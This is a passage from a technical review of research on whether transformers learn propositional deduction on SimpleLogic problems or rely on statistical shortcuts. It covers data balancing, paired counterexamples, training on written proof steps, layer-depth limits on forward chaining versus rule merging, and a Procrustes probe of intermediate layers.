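Zhang and colleagues conclude that such statistical features are inherent in logical reasoning, and that any data set will have them unless someone builds it to avoid them. This goes somewhat beyond what their argument supports. The inequality holds when everything else is fixed, but a generator changes several things at once. In LP, for example, fewer levels mean more propositions in the first level and so more facts, but also fewer rules connecting the levels, which mixes the effect of extra facts with the effect of missing rules.

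Vompa and Tammet measured how much this matters by computing the correlation between each feature and the answer on their own RP and LP problems. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Feature | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|
| number of rules | 0.277 | 0.416 |
| number of facts | 0.123 | −0.171 |
| rules per fact | −0.139 | 0.437 |
| branching factor | 0.082 | 0.102 |
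| rules with the query as conclusion | 0.486 | 0.090 |
| all occurrences of the query | 0.431 | −0.068 |

In LP, problems with more facts tend to have fewer provable queries, and the branching factor correlates with provability in the opposite direction from what Zhang and colleagues expected. The two groups' problems differ somewhat because Vompa and Tammet balance theirs on forward-chaining depth, which may explain the reversal in RP. Whatever the cause, monotonicity does not determine whether a feature correlates positively or negatively with provability in a finished data set.

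But the table strengthens the explanation of why the trained models failed. The most informative feature in RP is the number of rules that have the query as their conclusion, which is almost no help in predicting the answer in LP. The number of rules per fact correlates with the answer in opposite directions in RP and LP. A model that relies on features like these will do well on the kind of problems it trained on and badly on the other kind, even though the laws of logic are the same for both.

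### Taking away one feature

A correlation in the data doesn't prove that BERT uses it. To test whether BERT does, Zhang and colleagues made a version of RP in which the number of rules no longer predicts the answer.

The simplest way to balance the data is to delete problems until half of those with each number of rules are provable. But the model would then hardly ever see a large problem, because only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules would survive, compared with 6,822 of the 6,860 with 38 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the total size and the share of problems with each number of rules the same. To do this, they had to draw 5.6 million problems, ten times as many as they needed, and discard the surplus. Even then, they balanced only problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of RP. Going up to 110 would have required more than a hundred times the data.

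At proof depth 6, the accuracies in percent were:

| Trained on | Tested on RP | Tested on balanced RP | Tested on LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| balanced RP | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The RP-trained model loses 7.2 points when the number of rules stops being informative. Some of this drop may be due to difficulty, because balancing keeps relatively more of the unprovable problems with many rules, which may be harder. So Zhang and colleagues go a little too far when they write that the drop can only mean that the model was using the number of rules. The second row gives a rough idea of the effect of difficulty, since the model trained on balanced data also does 2.6 points worse on balanced RP than on ordinary RP. This leaves 4.6 points that extra difficulty doesn't explain, if the problems are equally hard for both models.

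The result on LP is better evidence that the feature gets in the way of learning. Training on balanced data raises LP accuracy from 57.3% to 68.1% without showing the model any LP problems. Balancing the number of rules can't have helped by making the training data more like LP in that respect, since the number of rules is even more informative in LP than in RP.

Still, balancing recovers only 10.8 of the 38.2 points between 95.5% on RP and 57.3% on LP. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other statistical features, which is plausible given how many there are, but they did not demonstrate it.

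They did show why removing the others in the same way is hopeless. Features are much more informative together than alone:

| Problems in RP with | Share provable | Data needed to balance them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

On problems that fit the last row, a program that knew only these three numbers and always answered "provable" would be right 99 times out of 100. The last column follows from the one before it. If a share p of the problems is provable, unprovable ones make up 1−p, and we need them to make up half. The generator therefore has to produce

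$$k=\frac{0.5}{1-p}$$

times as many problems, which gives 20 for p = 0.975. These figures are minimums, because they balance one combination of values and others may be more lopsided. The estimate applies to balancing by discarding problems. Constructing near-identical pairs with opposite answers, as Vompa and Tammet do, avoids much of this cost.

### A few real steps, then guessing

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason". Their results show this if reasoning means using a procedure that works on every problem in SimpleLogic.

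The models may still have done some deduction. The RP-trained model got 99.3% of LP problems right at proof depth 2, 96.0% at depth 3 and 90.4% at depth 4. None of its training problems came from the LP generator, and the features that help most on RP are almost useless on LP or favor the opposite answer. Counting therefore seems unlikely to produce such scores. The model probably performs a few real steps of deduction and guesses when the proof is longer.

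If the model runs out of steps on LP, it should also run out on RP, but the same model still gets 95.5% at proof depth 6 on RP. An imbalance that Vompa and Tammet found in problems selected by backward search may explain this. On the unprovable ones in RP, forward chaining usually stops after very few rounds.

A network that ran four correct rounds of forward chaining and then guessed if the process was unfinished would do well on deep RP problems and poorly on deep LP problems, as BERT did. If chaining had stopped by then without deriving the query, the network would correctly answer "not provable". If new propositions were still appearing, it would guess "provable". On RP, this guess would usually be right because forward chaining has already stopped on most unprovable problems. On LP, the true propositions form chains through the levels whether or not the query is one of them, so forward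 chaining often continues and the guess is wrong for unprovable queries.

This network might also do worse on balanced RP, because forward chaining probably runs longer on unprovable problems with many rules. The balancing experiment therefore doesn't rule it out. By the usual standard, the network still takes a shortcut, because its final guess depends on how the problems were sampled. But unlike a network that only counted, it would have a working mechanism for chaining rules.

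Accuracy alone can't show whether the models use deduction or statistical shortcuts, and Zhang and colleagues did not examine the trained models' internals. If BERT performed deductive steps, a probe should recover intermediate conclusions from its residual stream on LP problems of proof depth 3, and patching one of those conclusions should change the answer. The LP-trained model is less likely to work this way. Its 66.9% accuracy on RP problems of proof depth 1 gives little sign that it learned even one step that works on both kinds of problem.

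### Random problems are mostly easy

Another weakness of the early evidence is that randomly generated problems seldom need much deduction. Vompa and Tammet counted the RP problems at each proof depth and found that the number falls exponentially as depth increases. The same decline appears when every problem has exactly 30 propositions, 30 rules and 3 facts, so mixing small problems with large ones doesn't explain the scarcity of deep proofs. A test set sampled directly from the generator will therefore consist mostly of shallow problems, and a model can score well on average while failing the deeper ones. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of problems for each proof depth.

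*Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2021) raised the same objection against RuleTaker. Richardson and Sabharwal translated RuleTaker's problems into formulas, ran an ordinary solver on them, and recorded how often the solver had to pick a truth value and how often it had to backtrack. The median was zero for both. They then generated harder problems in the style of RuleTaker and tested models trained on the original data. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 59.6%, and that of T5, another pretrained transformer, fell from 97.5% to 57.7%.

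To find hard problems, they used a property of random 3-SAT. When formulas have few clauses per variable, almost all of them have a solution, and when they have many, almost none do. In a narrow region between these extremes, about half do. The number of clauses doesn't help in guessing the answer there, and solvers also take the longest. Choosing problems from this region therefore removes one statistical feature without having to generate and discard problems.

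The RuleTaker models' collapse on the hard problems isn't direct evidence about SimpleLogic. Those problems require guessing and backtracking, which RuleTaker doesn't train models to do. SimpleLogic never requires either, so the solver's statistics can't distinguish its easy problems from its hard ones. A model could have learned sound forward chaining and still fallen to 59.6%, because forward chaining isn't enough for the hard problems.

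The training experiment of Richardson and Sabharwal is more relevant here. They trained T5 on problems with ten variables, choosing them in three ways, and tested each model on easy and hard problems with five to ten variables:

| Training problems | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| only from the easy extremes | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| at random from the whole range | 89.7% | 78.7% |
| from the hard region | 92.4% | 86.4% |

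Training on randomly chosen problems was hardly better than training on easy ones. Training on hard problems improved performance on both hard and easy problems, but it did not produce a method that works at every size. The best model, trained on problems with 5 to 12 variables, correctly answered 80.7% of hard problems with 20 variables but only 51.8% of those with 50.

*Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) reports a similar pattern for restricted kinds of English sentences. The models overfitted to the simple problems that dominate random data, with an average gap of 25 percentage points on problems with long proofs. Models trained on proofs of at least 22 steps did well on proofs of at least 42 steps. Training on problems built around specific inference patterns worked less well. Some models failed to learn the patterns, and those that seemed to learn them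 did poorly on randomly generated problems.

*Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) tested whether training on SimpleLogic helps with other kinds of logic problem. Training RoBERTa on SimpleLogic did not improve its performance on the other data sets, and training on those data sets did not help with SimpleLogic, even though they include propositional logic and SimpleLogic uses only part of it. The paper suggests that the models had mostly learned statistical features. These results are weaker evidence than the comparison of RP and LP, because the data sets also differ in their wording, and a model that had learned to chain rules in one format might not recognise them in another.

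Some trained transformers still succeed when the problems change. On formulas of the sizes seen in training, the 3-SAT models of Pan and colleagues, which write out their steps, were almost perfect even on a test set in which satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas differ by a single token. These formulas have at least 16 tokens per variable, or 160 for ten variables, so counting features would hardly help tell them apart. The models also followed a correct procedure in most of their written steps. Since 3-SAT is harder than anything in SimpleLogic, BERT's failures may come less from transformers in general than from training a network to give the answer directly, with only the final label to learn from.

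The experiments with BERT, RoBERTa and T5, which date from around 2019, used fairly plain training on randomly drawn problems. More recent training methods give partly different results. Vompa and Tammet combined paired counterexamples with training on written steps. Up to proof depth 6, their deepest models, trained only on RP, answered LP problems directly almost as accurately as they did with chain of thought.

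## Can training be changed so that shortcuts stop paying?

Vompa and Tammet changed the training problems, the attention pattern and what the network learns to output. They kept the test that BERT had failed, training on RP problems up to proof depth 6 and then testing on LP. Their standard network is much smaller than BERT, with eight layers, vectors of 256 numbers and about 2.2 million weights. The changes together raised its accuracy on LP problems in a single pass from 56.8% to 85.7%.

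### Balancing problems by the right depth

Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of problems at each proof depth, but measured the depth of unprovable ones by backward search. Vompa and Tammet found that this leaves a clue to the answer.

Suppose A is the only fact, the rules are A→B, C→D and D→E, and the query is E. A backward search takes two steps, from E to D to C, before it fails. Forward chaining derives B and stops after one round. Adding another rule that leads to C makes the backward search longer, but forward chaining still stops after one round. In RP, forward chaining stops early on most unprovable problems, even when the backward search is long. A provable problem of proof depth 6 always needs six rounds. A network can therefore do well by guessing "provable" whenever there is a lot to derive.

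Vompa and Tammet instead balance problems by the forward count for both provable and unprovable queries. They sort problems into 14 groups, one for each combination of depth (0 to 6) and answer, and fill each group with 50,000 training problems.

This also fixes an imbalance in Zhang and colleagues' data, where the share of unprovable queries grows with depth. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) describe this imbalance in *Reasoning in Transformers*. One of their models, trained on LP, answered "not provable" too often on deep problems.

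The new measure probably doesn't remove the clue completely. For a provable query, the count ends when the query appears, but forward chaining may continue after that. If we add E→G and G→H to the worked example from the first section, E still has proof depth 3, but chaining runs for five rounds. On an unprovable problem of depth 3, chaining always stops after three rounds.

The unmodified network scores 56.8% on the balanced LP test set, slightly less than a program would score by only checking whether the query is a stated fact. That program would get all seven unprovable groups right, plus the provable group of depth 0, which makes 8 of the 14 groups, or 57.1%.

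Other logic datasets have had similar flaws. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a collection of formulas that were consistently larger on one side. Models trained on them lost at least 25% in accuracy on mirrored formulas.

### Near-identical problems with opposite answers

Balancing by depth still leaves the number of rules and many other statistical features as clues. To weaken them, Vompa and Tammet give each training problem a twin that looks almost the same but has the opposite answer. They build the twins with a method they call r2.

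To make an unprovable RP problem provable, r2 adds a rule that completes a proof of the query, then deletes an existing rule with the query as its conclusion. Here is a small example with the query E:

| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A, C | A, C |
| Rules | A→B, B∧C→D, F→E | A→B, B∧C→D, D→E |
| Number of rules | 3 | 3 |
| Rules with E as conclusion | 1 | 1 |
| Branching factor | 1.8 | 1.8 |
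| Different propositions | 6 | 5 |
| Answer | not provable | provable |

The problems differ in one symbol, F or D. To tell which is provable, a network has to find out whether F or D follows from the facts, and D takes two rounds of forward chaining.

Making a provable query unprovable is harder, because a query in RP often has several proofs and deleting one rule may not break them all. The method deletes rules or facts one at a time until no proof is left, each time choosing the deletion that keeps forward chaining going longest. It usually replaces a deleted rule with one that has the same conclusion but at least one premise that doesn't hold, and a deleted fact with another fact.

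The twins cancel most of the correlations in the original data. In RP, provable problems tend to have more rules. Their twins have about as many rules but are unprovable, so among the twins the correlation is reversed:

| Feature in RP | Originals | Twins | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| all occurrences of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| rules with the query as conclusion | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
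| rules per fact | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

The method works much better for the number of rules than for the number of rules per fact. It also takes fairly little computation. Making new twins for all 15 passes through the training data took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, while Zhang and colleagues spent 20 hours on 40 cores to balance the number of rules alone.

Vompa and Tammet also give a mathematical reason why twins discourage counting. Let φ(x) be the list of a problem's feature counts, and suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of them with weights w. If the scores of two twins are to differ by at least ε, the weights must satisfy

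$$\lVert w\rVert \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert \Delta\phi\rVert}$$

where Δφ is the difference between the twins' counts. The closer the twins, the larger the weights have to be, and training penalises large weights. In the example above, such a classifier could use only the number of different propositions, and a large weight on that number would cause errors on other problems.

The argument covers only weighted sums, but a transformer can compute more. Vompa and Tammet point out that a network might learn to recognise which problems r2 has edited, then apply the old correlations to the others.

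### Letting every rule read every other rule

With causal attention, a rule's representation can't include information from rules later in the text, however many layers the network has. This is a serious handicap here because Vompa and Tammet list the rules in random order, after the facts and before the query. If a proof has six rules that each depend on the one before, the chance that all six appear in a usable order is 1 in 720. Otherwise the network has to assemble part of the proof at later positions, such as the query's. Those positions can attend to all the earlier text, but there are few of them, and they would have to hold information about several rules at once. The query also can't affect how the rules are processed, because it comes after them.

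Vompa and Tammet therefore use bidirectional attention over the problem. Each rule can then pick up newly established premises in every layer, as in the hand-built network.

Bidirectional attention alone made no difference on LP, where accuracy was 56.8% with or without it. That fits the earlier results, since BERT reads in both directions and still failed. When the network trained on written steps, bidirectional attention raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 81.0%.

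### Training on answers and written steps together

The most effective change was to train the same network both to answer directly and to write out a chain of thought. A solver produces the written steps by forward chaining. It reads the rules from left to right, writes down the first new conclusion it can draw, and repeats this until it reaches the query or runs out of applicable rules. For the intact worked example, the steps are B, D and E.

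Each training sequence contains the problem, a marker followed by the direct answer, and a second marker followed by the steps. The attention mask lets the direct answer and the steps attend to the problem but not to each other. Without this mask, the network could attend to the direct answer while generating the steps and learn less from them.

Vompa and Tammet call this the corrective objective, but the mask blocks the direct answer from attending to the written proof, so the model can't use the proof to correct it. The computation is the same as if the two were separate training examples. Training on separate examples worked about as well, scoring 85.3% on LP compared with 85.7% for the combined sequence. Without any written steps, the same network scored 65.6%.

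The benefit must therefore come from the shared weights. To write B as the first step, the network has to find a rule whose premises are all facts, in a single pass through the layers. A network that answers directly by forward chaining must also start by finding such a rule. Training on written steps rewards the network for getting this part right, whereas training on only the final answer doesn't reward a correct first step unless the rest of the computation also works. Vompa and Tammet infer from the accuracies that the two tasks share parts of the computation, but they did not isolate those parts inside the network.

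### How much each change contributes

Vompa and Tammet trained 16 versions of the eight-layer network, one for each combination of joint training, bidirectional attention, paired examples and MLPs. Their standard network has no MLPs. The table shows how much each component changed the accuracy of direct answers on LP problems up to proof depth 6, averaged over pairs of networks that differ only in that component.

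| Component | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| joint training | +18.9 ± 8.4 |
| bidirectional attention | +8.4 ± 7.1 |
| paired examples, with joint training | +7.1 ± 3.0 |
| paired examples, without joint training | −0.6 ± 7.8 |
| MLPs | −2.4 ± 5.7 |

The ± values are standard deviations across the comparisons. They are large mainly because the components depend on each other, and they don't measure how much the result would vary if the same network were retrained from different random initial weights.

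A separate experiment with three runs per version tested whether paired examples help only because they double the amount of data. With joint training and bidirectional attention but no pairs, the networks averaged 76.9% on LP. Adding a twin for every problem raised this to 85.2%. Using half of the original problems, each with its twin, kept the total the same and gave 85.1%. The extra data therefore doesn't explain the gain. However, the gain at equal size is 8.2 ± 6.4 points, which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

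The result for MLPs is surprising, because the hand-built network uses its MLP to check that all premises hold. Attention is evidently enough for much of this work in the trained networks. However, MLPs raised LP accuracy from 85.9% to 95.9% in a version that applies one layer eight times instead of using eight different layers. The hand-built network also repeats a single layer, so this design may make it easier to learn one reusable step of deduction.

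These scores are hard to compare with BERT's because BERT is far larger, had already been trained on ordinary text, and was tested with the older depth balance. Averaged over proof depths 0 to 6, Zhang and colleagues' RP-trained BERT scored 88.2% on LP, compared with 85.7% for Vompa and Tammet's standard network and 95.9% for their version that repeats one layer. It is fairer to compare Vompa and Tammet's networks with each other.

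### Why removing shortcuts can stop learning

On LP, paired examples without joint training had almost no average effect. On RP, the networks' own training distribution, they did serious damage. The table gives accuracy in percent up to proof depth 6:

| Network | No joint training, no pairs | No joint training, pairs | Joint training, no pairs | Joint training, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| causal | 87.9 | 55.7 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
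| causal, with MLPs | 87.6 | 53.9 | 91.2 | 88.9 |
| bidirectional | 89.2 | 83.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| bidirectional, with MLPs | 91.8 | 53.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 |

Without joint training, three of the four networks trained on pairs lost the shortcut but learned nothing useful to replace it, and they did worse than the program that only checks whether the query is a fact.

Training improves a network through small changes to its weights, so it needs changes that make the answers slightly better straight away. Many such changes move the network toward counting rules, but few move it toward forward chaining, because getting one part of forward chaining right may not produce any more correct final answers.

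Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, studied this problem with a simpler task, in which the model is given a list of connections between points and must predict whether two points are in the same loop. The 2n points form either one large loop or two loops of n points each. Any n−1 connections look the same in both cases, so a model that uses fewer than n connections can't do better than chance. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 training steps. On random graphs, where the number of connections at each point is a useful clue, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps.

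Abbe and colleagues define the *globality degree* of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that give usable information about the answer, beyond how often each token occurs. They conjecture that transformers can efficiently start to learn a task only if this number stays fixed as the input grows. They prove part of this conjecture for a variant of the loop task, under technical assumptions.

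Paired examples make RP more like the loop task by removing clues that a network can get from a few tokens or a count. The resemblance is only partial, because a network can still solve problems of proof depth 0 or 1 from a few tokens. The bidirectional network without MLPs may have reached 83.3% this way, but that doesn't explain why the other three failed.

Written steps make the task easier to start learning because each step depends on few tokens. To write B, the network needs only the fact A and the rule A→B. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers could learn the loop task when training included suitable intermediate steps. They also argue that extra space for writing doesn't help if training doesn't guide what the network writes there. In experiments, Vompa and Tammet found that training on steps also improves answers when the network writes no steps.

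More layers did not make up for missing steps. With pairs and bidirectional attention but no joint training, a 16-layer network scored 52.3% on RP, while the eight-layer network scored 83.3%. Since a deeper network can compute more, the failure must come from training.

### Errors in the written steps

Vompa and Tammet also examined the mistakes that RP-trained networks make when they write out their reasoning on LP. They distinguish false derivations, where the network writes a conclusion that doesn't follow (a violation of soundness), from missed derivations, where it leaves out a conclusion that does (a violation of completeness).

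Bidirectional attention reduced both kinds of error, but false derivations remained more common. Paired examples brought the two kinds roughly into balance, mainly by reducing false derivations. This is probably because many twins contain a rule for the query with an unmet premise, and a network that checks only some of a rule's premises before applying it will often get these problems wrong. This analysis covers only written steps, so it doesn't show which kind of error is more common when the network answers directly.

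Vompa and Tammet then tried to improve their best networks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it the right ones. They rewarded correct final answers and, in some runs, added a small bonus or penalty for each step. One method, GRPO, did not meaningfully improve the networks on LP. Another, FlowRL, made them worse on deeper problems because they missed more derivations.

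Written proofs alone don't prevent shortcuts. Enström and colleagues trained BART, a pretrained transformer similar in size to BERT, to write a whole proof and then the answer. After training on RP, it scored only 84.5% on RP and 75.2% on LP. When they repeated the original BERT experiment, BERT scored 98.5% and 84.7%. BART did better on LP (83.2%) after training on the version of RP with a balanced number of rules, which suggests that it still used the number of rules as a shortcut when it could. This result doesn't contradict Vompa and Tammet's success with forward chaining, because BART's proofs came from backward chaining and it saw the training data only once.

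Enström and colleagues then had BART choose one rule at a time. An ordinary program checks whether the rule applies, adds its conclusion to the facts, and gives BART the updated problem. If the rule doesn't apply, BART tries again. This system got more than 99.8% right on every combination of training and test data, including training on RP and testing on LP. But the program does the chaining, and BART only has to find the next rule or recognise that the proof is over. The result shows that a transformer can learn a single step that works on both RP and LP, but it doesn't address the harder problem of linking several steps in one pass.

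In most of the few remaining errors, BART wrote a rule that isn't in the problem. It sometimes left out a premise, or wrote "courageous" where the rule said "fearless", a substitution that comes from its earlier training on ordinary text.

### What still limits the results

Vompa and Tammet give their network part of the solution in advance. Besides the vector for each proposition, the network receives vectors that mark its role, such as fact, query, premise or conclusion:

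$$\text{input}=\text{proposition vector}+\text{sum of role vectors}$$

The network's input marks D in D→E as part of a rule and as a premise. BERT had to infer this from sentences, and the hand-built network uses its first layer to do so. The experiments therefore don't show whether the same changes would work on plain text.

Success also depends on technical details of training. Vompa and Tammet had to apply weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, even to the few weights that rescale vectors between layers. When they didn't, every network they tested stayed near 50% accuracy, even with joint training, bidirectional attention and paired examples.

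In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that training for high average accuracy is unsuited to deduction, and that developers who add training data each time a model fails a new test will keep finding new failures. They propose exact learning instead, which requires a correct answer on every valid input. For a simple class of linear classifiers, they prove that training on samples leads to shortcuts unless developers use an enormous number of examples or tailor the learner and the data to the task.

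Vompa and Tammet tailored both without training on any LP problems, so the improvement on LP is not just a result of fitting that one test. It is still far from exact learning, since their standard eight-layer network gets 98.4% on RP, 96.9% on LP\* and 85.7% on LP.

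## What happens when proofs get deeper or rules have more premises?

The standard eight-layer network that Vompa and Tammet trained answers 85.7% of LP problems correctly in one pass, averaged over proof depths 0 to 6. At depth 6 alone, networks of this design average only 62%. More layers should help, because each one gives the network another chance to move information between rules, but how much they help depends on how the network uses them.

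### Two ways to spend layers

Consider a problem with the fact A, the rules A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, and the query E. Vompa and Tammet assume that in each layer, every position can receive information from the rest of the problem once and then process it. Under this assumption, forward chaining takes one layer per round. The alternative, rule combination, merges rules before using any facts.

| Layer | Forward chaining derives | Rule combination produces |
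|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A→C, B→D, C→E |
| 2 | C | A→E, which proves E because A is a fact |
| 3 | D | – |
| 4 | E | – |

Rule combination turns the chain of four rules into a chain of two (A→C and C→E), and then into a single rule. Since each layer halves the chain, a proof of depth δ needs about log₂ δ layers. A proof of depth 6 needs three layers instead of six, and a proof of depth 1,000 needs ten.

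Using fewer layers requires extra work, because all positions work in parallel and nothing in the first layer indicates which merged rules the proof will need. The proof doesn't use B→D, and the second layer also produces B→E, which the proof doesn't use either.

### How many steps fit into a few layers?

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that transformers can solve by this kind of doubling. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The task repeats this lookup, or hop, k times. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the *a* before the final *a* is followed by *b*, so one hop gives *b*. The *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so two hops give *c*.

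Each position can first look up where one hop leads. It can then read the result stored there to get two hops along, and repeat this step to reach four hops, then eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, with one attention head per layer and vectors whose length doesn't grow with k, so six layers are enough for sixteen hops.

Trained transformers learned solutions similar to the construction. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. The six-layer network did well at every number of hops, the five-layer network up to 8 and the four-layer network up to 4. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate hops that the construction computes.

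They also argue that the number of layers has to grow with log k, but this depends on an unproved conjecture about many computers that each have limited memory and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that these computers need a number of rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one loop of N points from two loops of N/2, a task much like the loop task of Abbe and colleagues. The argument also requires that the vector length multiplied by the number of heads grows more slowly than k. It places few other limits on the transformer, since each position may compute any function of its own vector.

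A one-layer transformer that writes out its steps can't use the same doubling shortcut. It must write at least k tokens to follow k hops, unless it is very wide.

The hop task is easier than a logic problem in that every hop leads to an earlier position, which causal attention can always reach, whereas the rules of a logic problem can come in any order. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the steps of a chain appear in any order. Their network reads pairs such as (A, B) and (B, C), which we can treat as one-premise rules, followed by a starting letter. It must output the letter that comes a given number of steps after the starting letter in the chain.

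They model attention with a few simple operations. In the first layer, the second letter of each pair picks up the first. In each later layer, a position collects everything stored at every earlier position with which it shares a letter. Under these assumptions, a network with L attention layers can follow at most S steps, where

$$2^{L-1}-1\;\le\;S\;\le\;\frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

The exact maximum number of steps depends on the order of the pairs. It is 3 or 4 for three layers, between 7 and 13 for four, and between 127 and 1,093 for eight.

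The lower figure comes from doubling. The higher one is possible because a rule in the middle of a chain can merge with its neighbours on both sides at once. Suppose a three-layer network starts from A and has to reach E, four steps away. In the second layer, the starting position gets B, while the position of C→D reads B→C and D→E and stores the combined B→E. In the third layer, the starting position reads B→E and gets E. With causal attention, this works only if C→D comes after both of its neighbours in the text, which happens in a third of random orders.

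Consistent with this, a trained three-layer network solved three-step problems perfectly but scored 46.1% on four-step problems and 25.1% on five-step problems. On four-step problems, it scored about 90% when C→D came after both neighbours and about 20% when it didn't. Tian and colleagues tested the network on pairs that did not occur in training, so it can't have memorised them.

The bounds apply only to this model of attention, not to all transformers. They also assume a single chain without branches or loops, and very large vectors. For a nine-token input and three layers, the explicit construction uses at least 560 numbers per vocabulary word, and that number roughly triples with each extra layer. The most important limitation for SimpleLogic is that every rule in these results has only one premise.

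### Why merging breaks down with several premises

Merging two one-premise rules always gives another one-premise rule. With 30 propositions, there are only 30 × 29 = 870 such rules, which limits how many results the network has to track.

Rules with several premises gain more premises when they merge. From A∧B→C, F∧G→D and C∧D→E we get A∧B∧F∧G→E, which has four premises. If each of those premises is the conclusion of another two-premise rule, the next round of merging can produce a rule with eight.

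The number of possibilities grows further when several rules lead to the same proposition. If two rules lead to C and two lead to D, there are four ways to replace both premises of C∧D→E, and a solver can't determine which will be useful without checking the facts. With 30 propositions, a rule for E could have any set of the other 29 as its premises, so E alone has more than 500 million possible rules.

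Forward chaining avoids this growth because it only needs to record whether each proposition is established. A rule with three premises takes three lookups instead of one, and the record stays the same size.

A solver can keep the merged rules small by merging them in a good order, but Vompa and Tammet point out that finding the best order is NP-hard. They conclude that a network with only logarithmically many layers would need exponentially more attention heads, and larger ones, as the number of premises grows. If networks use whichever method is practical, they should need few layers for one-premise problems but one layer per round when rules have three premises.

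### Accuracy with one premise and with three

To test this, Vompa and Tammet trained networks with two, four and eight layers on RP problems whose rules have one to three premises. They then tested them on RP problems in which every rule has the same number of premises. These are the accuracies in percent at proof depth 6, averaged over three runs, for direct answers and vectors of 256 numbers:

| Layers | RP, one premise | RP, two premises | RP, three premises | LP, one to three premises |
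|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 68 | 59 | 53 |
| 4 | 92 | 77 | 60 | 57 |
| 8 | 95 | 93 | 81 | 62 |

With one premise per rule, four-layer models do almost as well as eight-layer models. With three premises, four-layer models are barely better than two-layer models, and the big improvement comes at eight layers. Eight is the only size in the table with enough layers for six rounds of forward chaining.

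The four-layer network's results at different proof depths fit the same explanation:

| Proof depth | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP, one premise | 97 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 92 |
| RP, three premises | 89 | 78 | 70 | 65 | 60 |

Accuracy falls steadily with proof depth on three-premise problems but hardly falls on one-premise problems. The steady fall would be expected if the network runs out of layers.

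But some of these scores are higher than either method could achieve. Merging pairs of rules twice covers a chain of only four rules, and Tian and colleagues calculate that a two-layer network can follow only one step. The two-layer network still gets 85% of one-premise problems right at proof depth 6, so it probably uses statistical features as well. These features may be more useful in one-premise problems, which would explain part of the gap between the columns. Problems with exactly three premises per rule also complicate the comparison because they differ from the training problems, which average two.

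The number of premises also doesn't explain why LP is hard. Rules in the LP test problems have 1.68 premises on average, fewer than in ordinary RP problems, but every network does worse on LP than on any kind of RP problem in the table.

Vompa and Tammet also varied the length of the vectors from 128 to 512 numbers. At proof depths 5 and 6, only the four-layer networks improved significantly. On RP problems with two or three premises per rule, for example, their accuracy at proof depth 6 rose from 63% to 72%. Vompa and Tammet reason that four layers are too few for forward chaining at these depths, so the network has to merge rules, and longer vectors leave more room for the merged rules' premises. An eight-layer network, they argue, can chain forward and needs to look up only three premises at a time. The results fit this explanation, but they ran each size only three times, and the eight-layer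 networks had less room to improve on most of the tests.

### When does the answer become readable?

If a network finishes merging rules by the third layer, a probe might read the answer there. This is hard to check with an ordinary linear probe, because each layer changes how the residual stream encodes information, and a probe trained on one layer often fails on the next.

Vompa and Tammet assume that much of this change is a rotation of the whole space of vectors, and they undo it. They collect the residual-stream vectors at layer ℓ as the rows of a matrix $H^{(\ell)}$, do the same for the last layer L, and look for the matrix R that minimises

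$$\lVert H^{(\ell)}R-H^{(L)}\rVert_F$$

This expression measures the total distance between the two sets of vectors. R must be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the vectors but can't change their lengths or the angles between them. This is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which is why the method is called a Procrustes probe.

The probe then treats the rotated vectors as if they came from the last layer. It normalises them, compares them with the network's own output vectors for "provable" and "not provable", and converts the two scores into probabilities. This gives roughly the answer the network would produce if it stopped at layer ℓ.

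One check supports the assumption about rotations. In later layers, the residual stream resembles the role vectors in the network's input less and less, but Vompa and Tammet recover much of the similarity by rotating it back.

They applied the probe to an eight-layer network at the position of the query. When every rule had one premise, the probability of the correct answer levelled off at about layer log₂ δ, rounded up, for at least three quarters of the problems, where δ is the proof depth. For a proof depth of 6, this is layer 3. When every rule had three premises, the probability didn't level off until layer δ, which is layer 6 for the same depth. Both results match the predictions that the network would use rule combination when rules have one premise and forward chaining when they have three.

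Vompa and Tammet call the probe training-free because they don't fit it to the correct answers. However, they do fit R to the last layer, where the network has already computed its answer. R is an orthogonal matrix, which has 32,640 adjustable quantities for vectors of 256 numbers. The fit could turn a statistical feature that correlates with the answer towards the "provable" direction. If so, an early reading would reflect a good guess rather than a finished proof.

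### From 8 to 128 layers

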